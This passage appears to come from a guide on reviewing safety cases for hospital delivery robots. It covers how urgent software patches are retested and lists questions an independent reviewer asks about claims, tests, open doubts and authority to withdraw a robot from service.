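Patches belong on this list, even urgent ones. The hospital can install an urgent patch first and repeat the affected tests afterwards, running the cart at reduced speed until the tests are complete.

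The reviewer should be somebody who did not write the case and loses nothing if the robots start late. A few questions will expose most weak cases:

1. Which robot, software version, places and injuries does the top claim cover?
2. Which single device, account or person can change two protections at once?
3. Did every test use the present software, settings and load?
4. What result would have made the team reject the claim, and who tried to produce it?
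5. Which doubts are still open, who accepted each one, and until what date?
6. Who would notice an event that should reopen the case, and can that person take the robot out of service?
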